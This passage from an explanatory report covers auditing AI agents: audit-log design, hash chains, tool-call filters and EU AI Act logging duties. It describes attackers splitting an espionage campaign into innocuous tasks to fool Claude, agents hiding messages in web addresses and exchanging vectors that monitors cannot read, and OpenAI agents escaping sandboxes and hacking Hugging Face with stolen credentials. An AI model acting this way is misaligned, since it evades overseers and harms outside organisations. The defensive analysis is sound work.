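The last check needs no AI, but somebody had to think of grouping refunds by order. Comparing every transcript with every other is impractical, because 720 refunds a day produce 258,840 possible pairs, and a scheme might involve more than two transcripts. A company therefore has to choose what links runs, such as an order, a file, an account or a web address, and then have a monitor read each group as one case.

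Attackers can exploit the lack of such links. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. They split the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work without the full context. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and then spent ten days mapping its extent.

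Agents can also produce the same pattern without an attacker, as they did with the notes on OpenAI's package server. In other training runs, OpenAI found messages that agents had written into web addresses on a shared index page. In the company's made-up example, the end of an address decodes to "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?".

A monitor that reads the sender's actions would see a request for an odd web address. In the recipient's transcript, it would see an agent opening an index page. Detecting the conversation requires connecting the two. Reasoning text makes this easier because the sender may explain what the address is for. OpenAI found these cases by searching reasoning text, but it did so after the July incident, when it knew that agents might be talking to one another.

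In July, OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs for a long-running model. Such monitoring can connect an agent's harmless-looking first step with a harmful step hours later, as long as the same agent took both. To connect separate runs, it would also need links such as AgentLoupe's file labels, which work only on one machine.

### Agents that exchange vectors

Some researchers have agents pass work to each other without any text. A language model caches the numbers it has computed for the text so far, so that it doesn't have to process that text again for every new token. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this cache to pass work between agents.

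The first agent reasons without writing text. It takes the activations from its last layer, adjusts them to the format of an ordinary input and feeds them back into itself for a set number of steps. It then passes its cache to the next agent, which continues from there. Only the last agent writes text, which is the answer.

The method requires no extra training. On nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming, it was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives, used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and ran about four times as fast. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to different models by training a small network to convert one model's cache for use by another. It was about 3% to 5% more accurate than communication in text and roughly twice as fast.

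These gains come from removing the text a monitor would read. In the refund example, the order agent's report of $440 would become a block of numbers. A trace could still record that the handover happened, how long it took and how large the block was. The wrong figure would first appear in words when the last agent announced the refund, so an investigator could not search the earlier messages for it.

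The company could save the blocks and try to translate them later, but the tools are not ready for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers for particular models. A verbalizer also describes one activation at a time, while a cache covers many layers and tokens. A company that uses different models would probably need a translator for each one and a way to check the translations.

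Companies that rent models through ordinary commercial APIs are unlikely to face this problem soon, because those APIs do not let customers pass a cache from one model to another. AI developers and anyone who runs open models on their own machines can use the technique. They could instead require agents to communicate in text, which is slower. They could also have each agent write a text copy of its message alongside the vectors, but the next agent would act on the vectors, and the copy might not match them.

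## Records designed for later audit

In most of these cases, investigators had to work with whatever records had survived. A company can instead decide in advance what an auditor will need and build its agents to record it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a record must contain.

The paper's main example is an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. An auditor has to find out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. The paper defines accountability as the ability to answer these questions, and auditability as the system property that makes answering them possible. It argues that no agent system can have accountability without auditability.

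### The five conditions

The paper describes the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν indicates whether the action complied with the rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the record's protection against changes. Each part depends on one condition.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | Main measures |
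|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| Coverage of the whole run | The context, including retries, approvals and handovers | Share of phases recorded; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Checkable policies | Whether the action followed the rules | Share of rules that the record can decide; audit detection latency |
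| Attributable responsibility | Who or what caused the action | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; average length of the recovered chain |
| Trustworthy evidence | Whether anyone has changed the record | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

The measures come in pairs because a record can score well on one and badly on the other. The default trace of the $440 refund has a span for each of the five tool calls, so it covers 100% of them. But if an auditor needs six fields to reconstruct a call (the agent, tool, time, arguments, result and approval) and the trace keeps only the first three, half the necessary information is missing. Similarly, a record that misses one of ten phases covers 90% of the phases, whether the missing phase took one step or a thousand.

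Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if seven of these measures reach thresholds that the operator chooses. They give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so for now two companies could both call their agents auditable and mean very different things.

### Audit detection latency

One of the measures deals directly with delay:

audit detection latency = t(detect) − t(violate)

Latency runs from the first action that breaks the rule to the earliest time when the record contains enough to establish the violation, even if nobody has read it. If the shop had stored the amount of the $440 refund and the price of the returned item, the latency would have been the five seconds the record took to arrive, but the detection delay would still have been about nineteen and a half hours.

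A company could therefore report a very short latency while its staff learned of every violation a day late. The measure is also undefined for violations that nobody detects, so an average leaves out the worst cases. Latency is not among the seven measures with thresholds, so a system that takes a month to reveal a violation can still count as auditable.

### An email that needed approval

Suppose the online shop has a rule that an agent may email a customer's order history only after a member of staff has approved that version of the text. An agent writes a first version, which an automatic check blocks, and then rewrites it. Dana, who works for the shop, approves version 2 at 09:10, and the agent sends an email at 09:12. Here are three records that such a run might leave:

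| Approval entry | Sending entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dana approved version 2 at 09:10 | Agent sent version 2 at 09:12 | Complies |
| Dana approved version 2 at 09:10 | Agent sent version 3 at 09:12 | Violates |
| Dana approved a text at 09:10 | Agent sent a text at 09:12 | Undecidable |

The last record could have come from either of the other two runs, so no analysis can determine which one took place. Logging thousands more emails in the same format would not help.

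Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Let π be a rule, F(π) the fields needed to decide it, and S(π) the steps that could supply those fields. Let R(s, L) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the record L. Then:

if some f in F(π) is missing from R(s, L) for every s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof is that an auditor needs every field in F(π) to decide the rule, and f is missing from every step that could have supplied it. If four of the shop's ten rules depend on the version of a text, leaving out that field reduces the share of decidable rules to 60%.

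The paper acknowledges that the result is not deep. The result is also slightly too strong for rules with several parts, because a missing field makes a rule undecidable only in runs where the verdict depends on that field. For example, if the record reliably showed that the only approval came at 09:15, three minutes after the email, an auditor could conclude that the agent broke the rule without knowing which version it sent.

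If a record has no approval entry, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval. The shop could require an entry at the start and end of every approval step, including those that end in refusal. The paper suggests such markers but leaves the problem open.

Some experimental evidence supports designing records around rules. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an automated check that detected 63.6% of policy violations from the agents' original records. Many of those agents had no structured way to record events such as a user's consent. After developers changed the agents to record policy-relevant information explicitly, the check detected 79.8%.

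This comparison is useful because a low detection rate can come from either a thin record or a weak method of reading it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score alone does not distinguish the two. Here, a better record added 16 percentage points to the detection rate, but the check still missed one violation in five.

### A log with three entries

The integrity scale runs from a log that anyone can edit unnoticed (level 0), through one that only allows additions (level 1), to hash-chained (level 2) and digitally signed (level 3) logs. In a hash chain, software calculates a short code for each entry from the entry's text and the code before it:

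h(i) = hash(h(i−1) followed by entry i)

Suppose the shop's agent did send the wrong version. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10, Dana approves version 2 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:12, agent sends version 3 | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 09:13, mail server accepts the message | b904 | 2fa8 |

Someone who wants to hide the violation changes "version 3" to "version 2" in the second entry. An auditor who recalculates that entry's code gets, say, 51d3 instead of b904. If the culprit also replaces b904 with 51d3, the third entry's code no longer matches, because it depends on b904.

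But a culprit who can write to the whole log can recalculate every later code, so the altered chain passes the check. Digital signatures prevent this. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the private key can calculate new codes but cannot sign them.

| What happens | Hash chain alone | Hash chain with signatures |
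|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 and nothing else | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits entry 2 and recalculates the later codes | Not detected | Detected, unless the culprit has the key |
| Someone deletes entry 3 | Not detected | Not detected |
| The software writes "version 2" while sending version 3 | Not detected | Not detected |
| The email goes out and no software writes an entry | Not detected | Not detected |

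Signatures give weak protection against a company that wants to rewrite its own history, because the company usually holds the key. Regularly giving the latest code to an outsider helps guard against both rewriting and deletion. If a customer or an auditor already holds 2fa8, the shop cannot later present a log that ends at b904.

None of these arrangements helps with the last two rows. An auditor needs an independent source for those, as with the false tool results in OpenAI's July transcripts. Here, that source is the mail provider's copy of what the agent sent. Signing an old log doesn't help either, because the signature only protects it against changes made after signing.

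Several organisations are building logs of this kind. Microsoft uses hash-chained logs in its software for controlling agents' tool calls. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an Internet standard with mandatory fields for an agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. The draft requires hash chaining but leaves signatures optional, so someone could still recalculate the codes in a log that follows it. A log with only those four kinds of field also would not show whether the shop's email rule was followed.

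### When the newest entries disappear

A crash can remove the end of a log as effectively as deliberate deletion can. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that decides whether each tool call may run. The system saves each decision in a hash chain before returning it, and returns an error if the save fails.

Shaw sent the system 155,946 requests across 70 runs. In most runs, he also crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected one of its parts, or filled its storage. He then compared the chain with the clients' own records of the answers they received. Every decision that reached a client was in the chain.

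Shaw next changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each save before the data reached the disk. He crashed the database in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, and seven were lost in total. All five chains still passed verification, so an auditor with only the chain would have had no reason to suspect a loss.

The main runs also produced the opposite discrepancy. The chain contained 287 decisions that never reached the client, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second timeout of the product's client software. In its strict setting, that software refuses the call when it gets no answer in time, so an entry that permits a $440 refund does not prove that the refund took place.

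Saving each decision before the call runs limits the system's speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second. The shop makes only about 150 tool calls an hour, so this limit would not affect it. An outage would matter more, because the system refused almost every request while its database was down. Companies can instead let calls run during an outage and save a marker that they ran without a decision. This is the default, so a company that wants no action without a recorded decision has to change the setting.

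### A security scan of six projects

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies. One is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which both write software. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which reads Python code and configuration files without running them. It looks for patterns such as a password in a file, or a calculator tool that runs any text from the model as code.

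The scan produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of all findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. In a separate test with 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. It does not follow data from one function to another, so it can miss flaws that span several functions.

The scan's results give good reason to worry about these projects, but they measure security and are little help in judging whether an auditor could reconstruct what the projects' agents did. The paper argues that auditability requires security, because a tool that accepts unchecked input cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That holds if an attacker uses the tool to get at the log. But a badly secured calculator can still have an excellent log on another machine, and even perfect security doesn't guarantee that a tool has a log at all.

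The raw count may also overstate the problems. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, a personal assistant, automatic sorting classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms. Many of those 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plug-ins, so the other projects may have a lower rate of false alarms. Of the 617 findings in the six projects, 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

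Inspection before a run also has limits when checking for things other than auditability. Zhao and colleagues tested methods for spotting unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. They scored each method out of 1, penalising both missed cases and false alarms. Flagging every permission as unnecessary scored 0.60, a rule-based scanner 0.65, and the best language model 0.70.

### Checking tool calls before they run

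The study of live monitoring uses *Aegis*, a tool by Yuan, Su and Zhao that shares its name with the dataset of inserted errors but is a different project. It holds each tool call until it has checked it, and then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The check has three stages:

- The software extracts every piece of text from the call's arguments, including text buried in nested structures.
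- It compares the text with 22 patterns of known attacks, such as commands hidden in a database query.
- It applies the company's own rules, for example that an agent may read a database but not change it.

If a call needs approval, the agent waits up to five minutes. Aegis records the decision in a signed hash chain, which puts it at level 3.

In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had assembled. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing the word "OR". Over 1,000 calls on a local setup, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a model takes to answer.

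The perfect score is limited evidence, because a filter that missed 6% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 48 in a row. More importantly, the researchers took the attacks from documented techniques, which a list of known patterns is good at catching. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Like Mishra and Sharad's gateway, it also misses any call that bypasses it.

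The shop makes 3,600 tool calls a day, so a 1.2% false-alarm rate would mean about 43 false alarms a day. Staff could handle that only if someone were available within five minutes at any hour. Aegis's attack patterns would not have caught the $440 refund, because nothing in the call looked like an attack. The shop would still have needed its own rule about refund amounts.

The 8.3 milliseconds reported for Aegis cover reading the call, sending it to the checking service, classifying it and applying the rules. Saving the record is not listed. In Shaw's system, which waits for the record to reach the disk, the median response took 32 milliseconds. The two tests used different machines and software, but guaranteeing a record probably adds more delay than the Aegis figure suggests. Even a 32-millisecond delay would be acceptable for nearly any agent.

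### Recovering authorship from the text

Sometimes only the final text survives, such as when someone pastes an agent's report into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the text as an agent writes it. A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key.

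One token reveals almost nothing about which agent wrote it, but the pattern becomes clearer over a longer passage. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a 64-token window along the text and scores the tokens in the window against each agent's key. A change in the best match suggests that another agent has taken over.

With teams of four to six agents, the hidden-signal method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. A statistical method without the signal, which compared each passage with a profile of each agent, assigned 73% to 77% correctly. The signal therefore improved accuracy, but much of the accuracy was possible from the agents' writing alone.

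The researchers then tested whether the method could help with failure attribution. They took failed runs from Who&When, removed the agents' names, used the signals to restore them, and asked a small language model which agent had caused the failure.

| How the model read the log | Full log | Names removed, with signals | Names removed, without signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.2% | 24.5% | 4.2% |
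| Binary search | 42.7% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Step by step | 33.1% | 21.5% | 0% |

Accuracy fell by more than half for the best method. The remaining accuracy, 21.5% to 24.5%, is close to the 20.6% that random guessing achieved in the original Who&When study, though *Auditable Agents* presents it as a sign that some accountability survives without logs. The comparison is rough because the 20.6% figure covers the whole collection, while this test used mainly the shorter logs. Still, the evidence is too weak to justify assigning blame.

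The method also requires every agent to cooperate and someone to control how the model picks its tokens. An organization that rents its models would normally need the provider to add the signals. The researchers did not study deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signals, but even ordinary editing weakens them. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the passages with unmarked text, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

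Tool calls are a particular problem because, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, most of the tokens carrying a text signal disappear when software turns an agent's decision into a structured record. A request to refund $440 is also much shorter than 64 tokens. And the signal identifies the agent that wrote a passage, which may not be the agent that made the mistake. If the orchestrator repeated the order agent's wrong figure in its own report, the text would carry the orchestrator's signal.

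### Why the framework covers actions

The framework requires a record of what the paper calls policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, file changes, approvals and handovers between agents, but not of everything that happens inside a model. Nian and colleagues argue that once an agent can affect the outside world, its failures belong to the whole system. Many come from changing tools, outside services, human approvals or the way agents are combined, and a record of the model's internal state would not explain those. The rules they consider, such as "this tool requires prior approval", also refer to actions that software can check.

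Recording handovers is a sensible place to start. Such a record would have included the order agent's report of $440, which was enough to find the mistake without the agent's reasoning. It would not have explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The harder problem is deciding in advance which actions are relevant. In May 2026, few people at OpenAI would have listed "saves a small file on the package server", so a record that left those files out could still have scored 100% for coverage. To calculate the score, an auditor also needs a second source that shows which actions took place, like the message board that METR and Redwood compared with the transcripts.

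The definitions also apply to only one run at a time, so each of the six refunds for the same toaster could have a complete, signed record and comply with every rule for a single conversation.

### Replies to objections

Nian and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that existing tracing tools are enough. They reply that a dashboard can list every prompt and tool without showing approvals, identifying the caller or offering any protection against changes. Their reply is convincing because OpenTelemetry's default traces have these gaps.

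A company has to be able to explain why it blocked an action, trace an action it allowed and identify a person who overrode the system. This is the paper's answer to anyone who might say that blocking harmful actions matters more than explaining them later, but it doesn't settle where a company with a limited budget should begin.

Another objection is that better-aligned models will make audits less important. The paper replies that even a perfectly aligned model may rely on a faulty tool or a mistaken approval, and that without records nobody could tell which. The invented kettle refund illustrates this, because none of its agents had bad intentions.

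The paper suggests limiting cost and protecting privacy by recording only the fields that the rules need, removing personal details and encrypting the rest. It also cites the delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but delay is a small part of the burden, because a company also has to store the records, protect them and pay people to read them. The paper acknowledges that it does not show how to keep detailed records while collecting as little personal data as possible.

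### The Auditability Card

The paper's practical proposal is a one-page disclosure called the Auditability Card. It has a question for each of the five conditions and one about missing logs. The researchers fill in a partial card for Aegis as an example:

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
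| Which policies can software check? | Rules that the company sets, with the decision saved beside each call |
| Whom can an auditor hold responsible? | The agent that made the call and its session, but only part of the chain before it |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain (level 3) |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery |

The card is useful because it makes weaknesses easy to see. Aegis is strong on single calls but weak on delegation, so a buyer with several agents would know to ask about handovers. In the refund case, Aegis would record that the payment agent sent $440, but an auditor might not be able to trace the figure back to the order agent.

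But suppliers would fill in their own cards, and the evidence behind this example also comes from the people who built the tools. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not yet fully audited a working system. A buyer could ask for a small version of that audit. The supplier's agent would send an email without the required approval, and someone who had not seen the run would have to work out from the record alone which rule the agent broke and who was responsible.

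## Who must keep agent records and who may read them

An Auditability Card would be voluntary, like most records that companies now keep about their agents. In the European Union, the AI Act will require some companies to keep logs and show them to regulators, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the logging duties until at least December 2027. The Act also leaves companies to decide most of what goes into the logs. A 2024 research proposal discussed what to log in more detail.

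### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures for finding out who is using an agent, where, how and why.

| Measure | What it records | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent is acting, and possibly which one | The company running the agent attaches it; the bank, website or agent at the other end reads it |
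| Real-time monitoring | Possibly nothing, since software can check each action and then forget it | The company running the agent, or a tool provider |
| Activity log | Selected inputs and outputs, possibly including reasoning and changes to memory | Both, each for the part it can see |

An identifier can be as simple as an extra line in a request's header. It may show only that some agent sent the request, or it may point to a particular agent and its "agent card", which could list the user, the developer, the agent's tools and permissions, and whether another agent started it. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to a card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down. Identifiers would also have shown which runs were writing notes on OpenAI's package server.

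Real-time monitoring suits business customers who don't want a supplier to store their data. But it may leave an auditor with no records to read, and it can catch only problems that are detectable immediately. Chan and colleagues suggest combining information from several agents, for example by checking whether prices set by different agents move together. If an agent makes a very large payment or starts many subagents, a monitor could also pause it until the user approves, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

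The company running an agent can log everything that goes in and out of it, while a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. The July intrusion showed why both sets of records are useful, since OpenAI had the transcripts but only Hugging Face could establish the damage. Chan and colleagues want more detailed logs for riskier uses. Some logs would have to outlast the agent, because harm may appear after it has stopped or after another agent has taken over its memory. Chan and colleagues do not test any of these measures, and they call for more research instead of immediate adoption.

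### Agents that users run themselves

Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on their own computer. The only person able to keep a full log may then have a reason not to keep one. Chan and colleagues propose turning to cloud companies and tool providers instead.

Cloud companies could look for customers running very large numbers of agents and ask them to prove that they use identifiers or logs, but this check would miss a single agent on a home computer. Banks and other services could refuse requests from agents without a trusted identifier, but an agent could use the website as a person would. Services might therefore demand proof that a human is involved in risky actions, and agents might then forge or steal identity documents. Agents could probably steal simple identifiers too, since OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

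These measures could also do harm. If people have agents shop, write and manage money for them, a log of the agents' activity would reveal much of those people's lives. A few firms dominate cloud computing, so a government that required them to monitor their customers could watch much of society. And if banks accepted only agents from certified companies, users might have to accept whatever logging those companies chose.

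Chan and colleagues would limit both the detail in the records and how many any one person can see. A researcher might get only totals, while an investigator could get a named user's records after showing a compelling need. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services and supporting free, open-source identifiers, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. Free identifiers would reduce the power of large companies, but a malicious user could get one as easily as anyone else. Investigators could link that user's actions together without learning who the user was.

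### Credentials for delegated work

An identifier alone does not show that anyone allowed the agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would show this. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent carries signed tokens that identify both it and the user and state what the user has allowed it to do. The service that receives the tokens can check the signatures before it acts and keep the tokens as evidence.

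Suppose the manager of the online shop wants to fill a warehouse job. She signs a credential that lets the shop's hiring agent send applications to an outside screening service until 31 March. The hiring agent then gives the service's agent a narrower credential that lets it score 60 applications but not contact the applicants. If the service's agent calls an applicant, an auditor can tell that it exceeded its authority. Ordinary traces often break at the boundary between companies because companies have security reasons to remove each other's trace identifiers. A credential can cross that boundary because it is meant to be shown to outsiders.

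In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposed a demonstration project based on existing standards but set no requirements. The centre asked for comments on several problems, including how to tie an agent's logged actions to the person who authorised them.

### The AI Act's duties on logs and incidents

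The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products (Annex I). The shop's refund agents and most coding agents would not normally qualify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates for high-risk systems.

| Article | Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
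|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | Provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | Same dates |
| 26 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer | Same dates |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

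A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the six-month rule for providers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override it.

The reporting duty in Article 73 probably binds nobody until December 2027, later than its stated date suggests. The amendment left the duty in place but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

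The logs must include events that help to identify risks, follow the system's performance after it goes on sale and monitor its operation, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a specific minimum list:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input that produced a match
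- the people who verified the result

BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company guide, misreads the Act by presenting a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for high-risk systems outside its list.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025, and EU lawmakers cited delays in standards generally as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Without a settled standard, two providers could keep very different logs and both believe they comply.

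Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that launches a hiring agent on 1 December 2027 could therefore sell it to private companies for years without the required logs. Replacing the agent's underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but the amendment does not settle this.

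A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The $440 refund would not count. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the worst cases. A provider that takes three months to notice an incident can therefore still meet the deadline, although it may have broken its separate duty to monitor the system.

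### A hiring task shared by two companies

Suppose the shop fills its warehouse job in March 2028, and the screening service's agent is new enough for the logging rules to apply. The shop's hiring agent sends the service's agent the 60 applications with the note "prefer steady work histories". The service's agent has a subagent score each application, then sends back six names. An applicant who spent two years caring for her mother is not among the six and suspects discrimination.

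| Record | Who could have it | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the request and the applications | Both companies | Probably, as part of the system's operation |
| The note about work histories | Both, if they save messages | Article 12 does not mention messages, but arguably yes |
| Messages between the service's agent and its subagent | The service | The same |
| Scores and shortlist | The service has both; the shop has the shortlist | Probably |
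| Reasoning text | The company that supplies the model | Article 12 does not mention it, so probably not |
| The manager's permission | The shop, and the service if it saved the credential | Not expressly |

The best argument for logging the note is that a preference for steady work histories could lead to discrimination, which makes the note relevant to identifying a risk. But the service has to decide what to log before it knows which messages will matter, so to be safe it would have to keep them all.

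*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* supports a broad reading of that article. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The same argument applies to a handover between two agents, though regulators may not accept it.

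The case for logging the reasoning is weaker. The service uses another company's model through an API and receives at most a summary of the reasoning. Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, and that company is not the provider of the hiring system. So perhaps nobody has to keep the reasoning behind the applicant's score.

It may also be unclear who the deployer is. The service is the provider of the screening agent because it sells the agent under its own name. The shop might be the deployer, since it uses the agent, but the service could hold both roles if it runs the agent itself and sells only the results. The shop could also be the provider of its own hiring agent, which may be a second high-risk system. Each company could then assume the other was keeping the important records.

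If the screening takes place on 3 March and both companies keep their logs for only six months, they may delete them on 3 September. An applicant who complains in October could find that the evidence was gone even though both companies had followed the retention rule.

Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act don't give the applicant a right to read the logs, although other rules give her some rights to an explanation and to her own data. An equality body could ask the national authority that supervises AI systems for documents, but only those kept under the Act. If the Act did not require the note, the equality body might not be able to get it.

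The measures proposed by Chan and colleagues would partly help. Identifiers would let an auditor match the two companies' logs, and a credential would show that the manager had allowed the handover. But the credential would not include the conversation itself. If neither company saved the note, an auditor could confirm that the screening was authorised without learning why the applicant did badly.

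### The Commission's powers and its inquiries

The amendment did not postpone the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and must report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the Office can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that it can also ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

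In the July amendment, the European Union also gave the AI Office powers over most AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's Codex. AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. They can also order the company to keep data, which may be the most useful power for an audit because logs might otherwise expire before anyone examines them. The right to enter premises is less useful when a developer's servers and staff are in the United States.

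So far, the Commission has asked for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests under the new powers dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

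On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July. If an investigation opens in mid-January, a company that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted that day's entries. OpenAI copied the agents' message board in July and let outsiders read many of the transcripts, so the main evidence is probably safe. After a less famous incident, a company might have kept much less.

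Incident reports should reach the regulator sooner, but only if companies file them. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged a missing report from OpenAI about a May incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission that month, but it is not clear that this was the same incident.

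### Whether the research exemption covers internal tests

The Commission's case depends partly on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

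OpenAI could argue that the exemption plainly covers ExploitGym, because the company was testing a prototype it never intended to release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around putting things on the market. He thinks experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

The Commission takes a broader view and told Tech Policy Press that the duty to assess and reduce risks lasts from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources similarly argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission is right, the exemption covers the experiment itself, but the provider must still consider what might go wrong.

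The Act's wording on real-world testing may not settle the matter either. The Act defines a real-world testing plan as a document that sets out a trial's objectives, methods, duration and monitoring. OpenAI had no such plan for an attack on Hugging Face, because it intended the agents to stay in their sandboxes. A regulator could reply that the agents affected real systems regardless of what OpenAI intended. That argument is somewhat stronger against Anthropic, because its models had internet access from the start.

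The Commission's case looks strongest for models already on sale. If GPT-5.6 Sol was available in the EU when agents ran on it in the July attack, that use was not pre-release testing. But nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased prototype, so the exemption could remove most of the attack from the Commission's case.

Timing could also cause a dispute, because the Hugging Face attack ended 20 days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, although the duties on model providers had applied since August 2025. Those powers may also suit a prototype poorly, since recalling a model that was never on the market would achieve nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that even with a released model, a provider can say it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggests that regulators say which safeguards they could require, possibly including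 restrictions on internet access until a provider has fixed the safety problems.

### Giving outsiders access

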